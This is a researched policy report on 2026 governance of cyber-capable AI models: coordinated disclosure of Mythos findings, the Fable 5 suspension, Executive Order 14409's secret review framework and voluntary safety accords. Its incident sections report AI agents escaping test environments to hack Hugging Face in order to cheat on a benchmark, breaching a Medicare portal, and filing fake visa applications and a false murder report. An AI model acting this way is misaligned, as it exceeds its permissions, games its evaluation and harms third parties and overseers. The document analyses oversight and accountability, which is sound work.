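For single flaws, the security profession has a settled practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, usually 90 days or until a patch is available, before publishing the details. The delay avoids giving attackers a working method before the maker has had time to fix the flaw. Eventual publication keeps pressure on the maker and gives users more reason to install the update.

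Anthropic followed this practice for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the three examples above before Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

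The practice depends on reports arriving slowly enough for someone to act on them. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. At that rate, a maintainer patching one serious flaw at a time would finish about six in 90 days. Secrecy also protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw, which becomes more likely as more people get capable models.

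Disclosure practice fits the model itself even less well than it fits individual bugs. A flaw in Firefox can be reported first to Mozilla, which can repair it, but a model that can attack almost any software has no obvious first recipient, because it threatens everyone who runs software and no single patch removes its abilities. Anthropic could use disclosure practice to decide where to send each bug report, but not to decide whether a German agency should learn about the model before an American bank, or when everyone else should be able to defend themselves with it.

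### The gap between finding and fixing

Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software. The table's May figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) and Openwall (2026). The later counts are by the security firm VulnCheck and appear in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

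| 2026 | Candidate flaws found | Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

The November figure of 4,866 comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By then, according to the ledger, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 6% in May. Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

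The ledger probably understates the repairs. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products, such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox. Even so, thousands of reported flaws were still unrepaired in November, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of what the model had flagged.

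Anthropic was responsible for part of the delay. In October it said that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates and that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers check the results themselves. Of the first 34 reports they assessed, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Anthropic and outside firms had earlier confirmed about 90% of a sample of serious findings. Curl was a hard test because earlier audits had left few real flaws to find, but its experience shows how unchecked reports can shift the work of validation from the finder to the maintainer.

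VulnCheck also pointed out that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because many of the flaws became public only once a fix existed, and the programme was meant to prevent attacks.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still get only low-risk help. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to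 Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of attacks.

The Commerce Department's export-control letter came three days later, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). A report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, triggered the letter. They had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the order took little capability away from attackers.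 However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

The harm to defenders was clearer. According to The Next Web (2026), European participants in Glasswing, including NATO, lost access without notice, and Downing Street was told there was "zero chance" of a British exemption when it asked for one. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign partners had to wait longer.

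To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose licensing, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it results in ordinary coding requests being refused more often. The company promised to take part in the federal vulnerability clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409.

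The company began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging such bypasses. It would rate them by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much work they take to use, and how easily others can learn them. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the Amazon finding was serious.

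### Speed against legitimacy

Anthropic could act quickly because it needed nobody's permission. Its partners were repairing software before the public knew the model existed, while CISA waited two months for access. The programmer Simon Willison thought restricting access was necessary to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*), and the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the process public-spirited. The official delays are not evidence of government slowness alone, since access also depended on Anthropic's terms.

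Those left out objected that a company had decided how exposed they would be. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told the New York Times that Anthropic could restrict access by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable". Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access so that none would be at a disadvantage, according to Retail Banker International. Following Nagel's advice in April would have given many more people access to a dangerous model and made a leak more likely. Levy Yeyati's complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic could have published its criteria and heard appeals without admitting everyone.

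The government did no better on this count in June. Its export order sorted users by nationality, cited national security without stating the specific concern, and cut off allies along with adversaries. Anthropic does not defend leaving these decisions to companies. In April it suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might be the best place for such work, and in June it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

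The argument from speed is strongest for the first few weeks, when software makers had to start repairs and any formal procedure would have delayed them. It explains much less well why hospitals and water companies were barely represented until June. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Qualifying security teams can apply, though Anthropic still decides which teams qualify.

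## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the federal government a role in choosing who gets access to dangerous AI models first. The order told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to write a voluntary framework for reviewing models that cross the test's threshold. The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but has not published it.

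Trump had planned to sign a draft on 21 May, and some accounts wrongly give that as the date of the order. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The draft gave the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials had pushed to cut to 14. The signed order allows 30 days and also adds the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise substantially the same. An even earlier draft would reportedly have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

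### The clauses of the order

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with new models. It directs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and Pentagon officials.

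The wording leaves some doubt about the extent of the NSA director's power. The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it might mean only that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the phrase more broadly, as also letting the director decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

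The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not unusually good at hacking would fall outside the order's definition. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

The next clause calls for the voluntary framework, which must let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give officials access to a covered model, and work with them to choose the trusted partners who will get it early. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

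The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe the 30 days as ending at public release instead. If a company planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so general release might follow a week or several months later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a two-day review would satisfy the order.

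Section 3 ends by barring its use to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The government gave up little by including this limit, according to Just Security, a legal journal, because the order invokes no statute that could support a permit system.

Section 2 contains a separate scheme for individual software flaws. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse must check that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs and patches should come first, and coordinate the search for vulnerabilities so that participants do not duplicate one another's work. These tasks had overwhelmed Anthropic and the volunteer maintainers.

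The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse appeared in July, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, but the government has not disclosed its partners or their terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies that courts might later subpoena the vulnerability data they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection from liability, but only for exchanges within its scope.

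### A hypothetical model in the process

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model, whose weights stay on its own servers, and suspects the model is very good at breaking into software. The process under the order would run as follows.

1. The company asks the government whether the model is covered. It may decline to ask, and nothing in the order obliges it to reveal that the model exists.

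2. Officials apply the classified benchmark and decide. The company may refuse to let them run the tests. If it agrees, it has no vote on the result and no appeal under the order, which creates no enforceable rights. A designation does not oblige the company to do anything, however, and it may stop cooperating at this point.

3. The company gives officials access for up to 30 days. It may decline, offer fewer days, or hold out for better protection of its trade secrets.

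4. The company and the government choose trusted partners. The company may decline to involve officials and pick its own partners, as Anthropic did in April. The order has no rule for settling a disagreement between the two sides.

5. The company releases the model to the partners and later to the public. Officials may ask for a delay or for stronger safeguards, and the company may refuse both, even if the review found something alarming.

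6. The partners find flaws in their software. The company and its partners may report them to the clearinghouse or handle them privately.

A company at the first step may not know whether its model is near the threshold, because officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray also noted that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when a federal agency sets a standard. A foreign developer would have another reason not to take part, because its own government might object to it giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

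### The framework completed in August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it.

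According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order relies on a measured cyber threshold. The framework's definition could also cover models that pose other dangers, or exclude a model that passes the threshold but is no longer the best available. The classified benchmark may clarify which models are covered, but a company without access to it cannot tell whether it does.

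Some practical terms are clearer. The government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log each person's access. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. The officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. Testing a late version gives a better picture of what customers will receive, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems.

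The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is an odd exclusion from a safety standpoint. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because the weights were on its own servers, but no company can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion makes more sense if the aim is an early look at the most capable American models, since the best open-weight models are Chinese, some months behind, and beyond the reach of a voluntary American scheme. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies the framework might later include open models.

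Companies that were not part of the discussions knew less about the framework. Industry figures worried that firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Smaller and open-source laboratories also feared that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", Fortune (2026) reported.

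### How voluntary the reviews are

Critics on the left and the right have said the arrangement amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it looked like a "de facto licensing regime" and could be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

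Much of their evidence comes from June and July, before the framework existed. When Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export-control letter on 12 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said he realised it meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic had not refused a review, since the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The episode therefore shows how much damage officials can do to a company that displeases them, but not that they punish companies for declining a review.

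OpenAI was the next to release a major model. On 25 June, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

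The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The two accounts can both be true if officials cleared the customers who received GPT-5.6 early but left the date of general release to OpenAI. But OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its products for eighteen days, so it had good reason to agree to a government request, whether or not the request was legally binding.

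"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on a few leading companies, but it overstates the rules. A licensing authority can refuse permission, and it normally has to give reasons that the applicant can challenge. Under the framework, officials have no formal power to refuse, and a company that gives in to informal pressure has no decision to challenge in court. No company appears to have publicly declined a review, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

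### Reviews since August

Altman has confirmed one review since the framework was finished, in which the administration examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." He considered the review productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, but the review's length and findings remain unpublished.

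OpenAI began giving Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. This was 30 days after the White House briefing, so officials either had started the review by the day of the briefing or took less than the full period.

Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and AISI did not receive it. The official's remark suggests that the administration expects to review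 every frontier model first, although the order lets developers refuse. It also partly answers the question, left open in August, of whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, since an ally may have to wait until US testing is complete.

### Attempts to obtain the text

Twenty-eight organisations, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Trump in a letter on 9 September to publish the framework. The unusual mix of signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour light regulation, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose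 the standards, requirements and structure.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued four agencies on 1 September, after requesting the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on public access to government records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's view that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them. The messages the government later listed support the claim about customers better than the claim about companies.

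The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, office director Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, its trusted partners, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both schemes.

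The reply came on 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. It did provide an index with a short description of each record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the contents:

| Records | Pages | Description in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July |
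| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May |
| 28 | 46 | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September |

The 28 messages are the most informative entry. The first was sent the day news broke of the limits on GPT-5.6, more than a month before the framework was finished, and the last was sent two weeks after Astra's launch. The government said it withheld them because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. This fits Altman's description of officials approving customers one at a time and suggests that companies proposed the names and officials cleared them.

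On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which dates from three days after the cancelled signing and discusses which powers each office has. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy to Axios, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, the government invoked the exemption for classified national security information and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. The government had also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September about producing records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration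 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early November, no court was known to have ruled on the exemptions.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. The NSA's tasks may draw on weaknesses or attack methods that foreign governments do not know it has discovered, and publishing them would help attackers. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well by recalling the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead train its model to fail those tasks. The score would then be a poor measure of what the model could do against a real target.

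Semafor's *View* argues that the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government a head start on new means of attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. The column also suggests there may not be much to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is immature. If the framework is short and unfinished, that would explain officials' reluctance to publish it. Some people in the industry told the Daily Signal that companies had received little guidance because the framework would change as the technology developed.

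These arguments are much weaker for the rest of the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". An attacker gains nothing obvious from learning how long a review lasts, which office runs it, or how a company can dispute the result. The case for secrecy is stronger for the names of trusted partners, because they would show thieves where to look for a powerful model. Yet Anthropic named 11 of its Glasswing partners in April, and the government could publish the rules for choosing partners without naming them.

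### Who checks the benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. A threshold set too high could let a dangerous model reach the public without a review, and outdated tests could falsely reassure officials. In either case, nobody outside the agencies would have the information needed to notice the mistake. The August framework reportedly spreads the reviews among several officials, which may reduce the NSA's control, but those officials all work for the same administration.

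Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the worry reasonable. There is no public evidence that officials have rejected a partner for political reasons, but such evidence would be unlikely to surface while the criteria and the messages are withheld.

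The Federation's proposed remedy, written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, would keep the benchmark classified. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards and how officials apply them. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government authorises cloud services after an outside assessment.

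This would make the assessors independent of the AI companies, but less clearly independent of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint and pay them. The assessors' staff could catch technical errors but might hesitate to embarrass their sponsor. The Federation admits that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers the cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time may be the harder constraint, because if handing over a model and getting a second opinion took a week, that would use almost a quarter of the 30-day window, which may already be short for thorough testing.

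The other half of the proposal would not use any review time. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A water company or regional hospital network could see in advance whether it qualified, and cite the published criteria if officials or a developer turned it away.

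## Incidents in 2026 and how the government learned of them

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Some US states set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but no general federal rule required the developers to tell the federal government. Governments learned of the intrusions from the victims or the companies, sometimes months later.

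The main public disclosures came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, reports a break-in by an AI agent it cannot identify |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, says OpenAI's agents also hacked one of its customers |
| By 6 August | Meta reports a testing incident |
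| By 10 September | Anthropic reports a further incident, having disclosed others over the summer |
| 24 September | Australia announces that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal in June |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has notified dozens of outside organisations |
| Early October | Anthropic says one of its models sent police a false murder report |
| By 16 October | OpenAI's published cases reach 19 |

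### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on the ExploitGym benchmark, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

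The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its own role around 20 July, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's first public statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but did not mention that this happened a week after the attack.

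OpenAI told law enforcement and other government authorities once it knew about the incident, a spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking government approval to release its most powerful model. This gave the company a strong reason to keep officials informed even without a legal duty.

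The public learned the rest in stages. On 28 July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used accounts on four outside services. On 26 August it disclosed that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that on-call staff had decided not to stop the evaluation. News emerged in September that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). By then Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can force a company to reveal details it left out of its own account, but an official has to know about an incident before issuing one.

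The model that did most of the hacking was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Executive Order 14409 ties government access to a planned release, so a review under the order might never have covered this model. Staff at Hugging Face, the victim, used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on proprietary models blocked their requests. OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme only afterwards.

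### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It viewed non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal held no patient histories or bank details, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). Government systems did not detect the breach.

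OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it. The company attributed the delay after the discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

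OpenAI's email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after it was sent, so the Australian government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had better channels. Defence Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then, though it is unclear whether Altman knew.

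New Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours but set no such deadline for an AI company whose agent breaks into someone else's system, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

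HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law. No court or prosecutor had tested that view, because the federal police did not open an investigation without a formal report of a crime.

In November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The government now plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

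### Cases at Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI's longer list

By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta had reported a model that reached beyond its test environment. Both companies made their reports in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that the publicity led them to search their records or to publish what they already knew.

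Two more Anthropic cases involved American public agencies. One of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic informed the department, which processed none of the applications and found no damage to its systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Another model sent Philadelphia police a report of a murder that had not happened. Anthropic told the police more than two months later, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Police can send officers to an address as soon as they receive a false report, so a notice two months later comes too late to prevent any harm.

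OpenAI's wider review found many more incidents. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company notified organisations when a model might have bypassed their security, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. Some of these organisations were government bodies. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected.

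OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies, though they may identify themselves. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and which organisations to notify, so neither the number of published cases nor the number of organisations notified reliably measures how often its agents misbehaved.

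### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, although some later reports name Altman. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

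The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
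3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The controls apply during training, so they could cover a research model that a review before release might miss, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. But none of the four layers requires anyone to tell a victim or the government about an incident. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord does not require publication.

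Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and no agency enforces it. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord sets no common auditing method, as Business Standard pointed out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, one auditor might inspect a company's logs and attack its test environment while another reads a second company's policies and interviews its staff, and both companies could report that they had met the third layer.

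The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but set no date or condition for doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

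### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day term. The Force is due to send Trump its recommendations by the end of that term, on 12 February 2027.

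Shortly before that meeting, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News found no mention of how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that did not report. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster, went too far in interpreting the warning as the end of voluntary disclosure. On 17 October Clayton said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

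The warning still has some influence on companies that saw the government take Anthropic's models offline in June. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic told the Force that the activity had stopped.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the Force, is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system was still a plan on 16 October, and by early December there was no public sign that it was operating. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

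The Medicare case shows why companies need a dedicated contact point that officials monitor around the clock. Other incidents suggest that the system would need to cover more than security breaches. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A system limited to security breaches might have missed the false murder report and the visa applications, because neither required a break-in. Australia's planned rules cover both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour.

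On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It will also develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force could help prosecutors respond once they learn of an incident, but it does not require developers to report one.

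### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, already has legal power to demand information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

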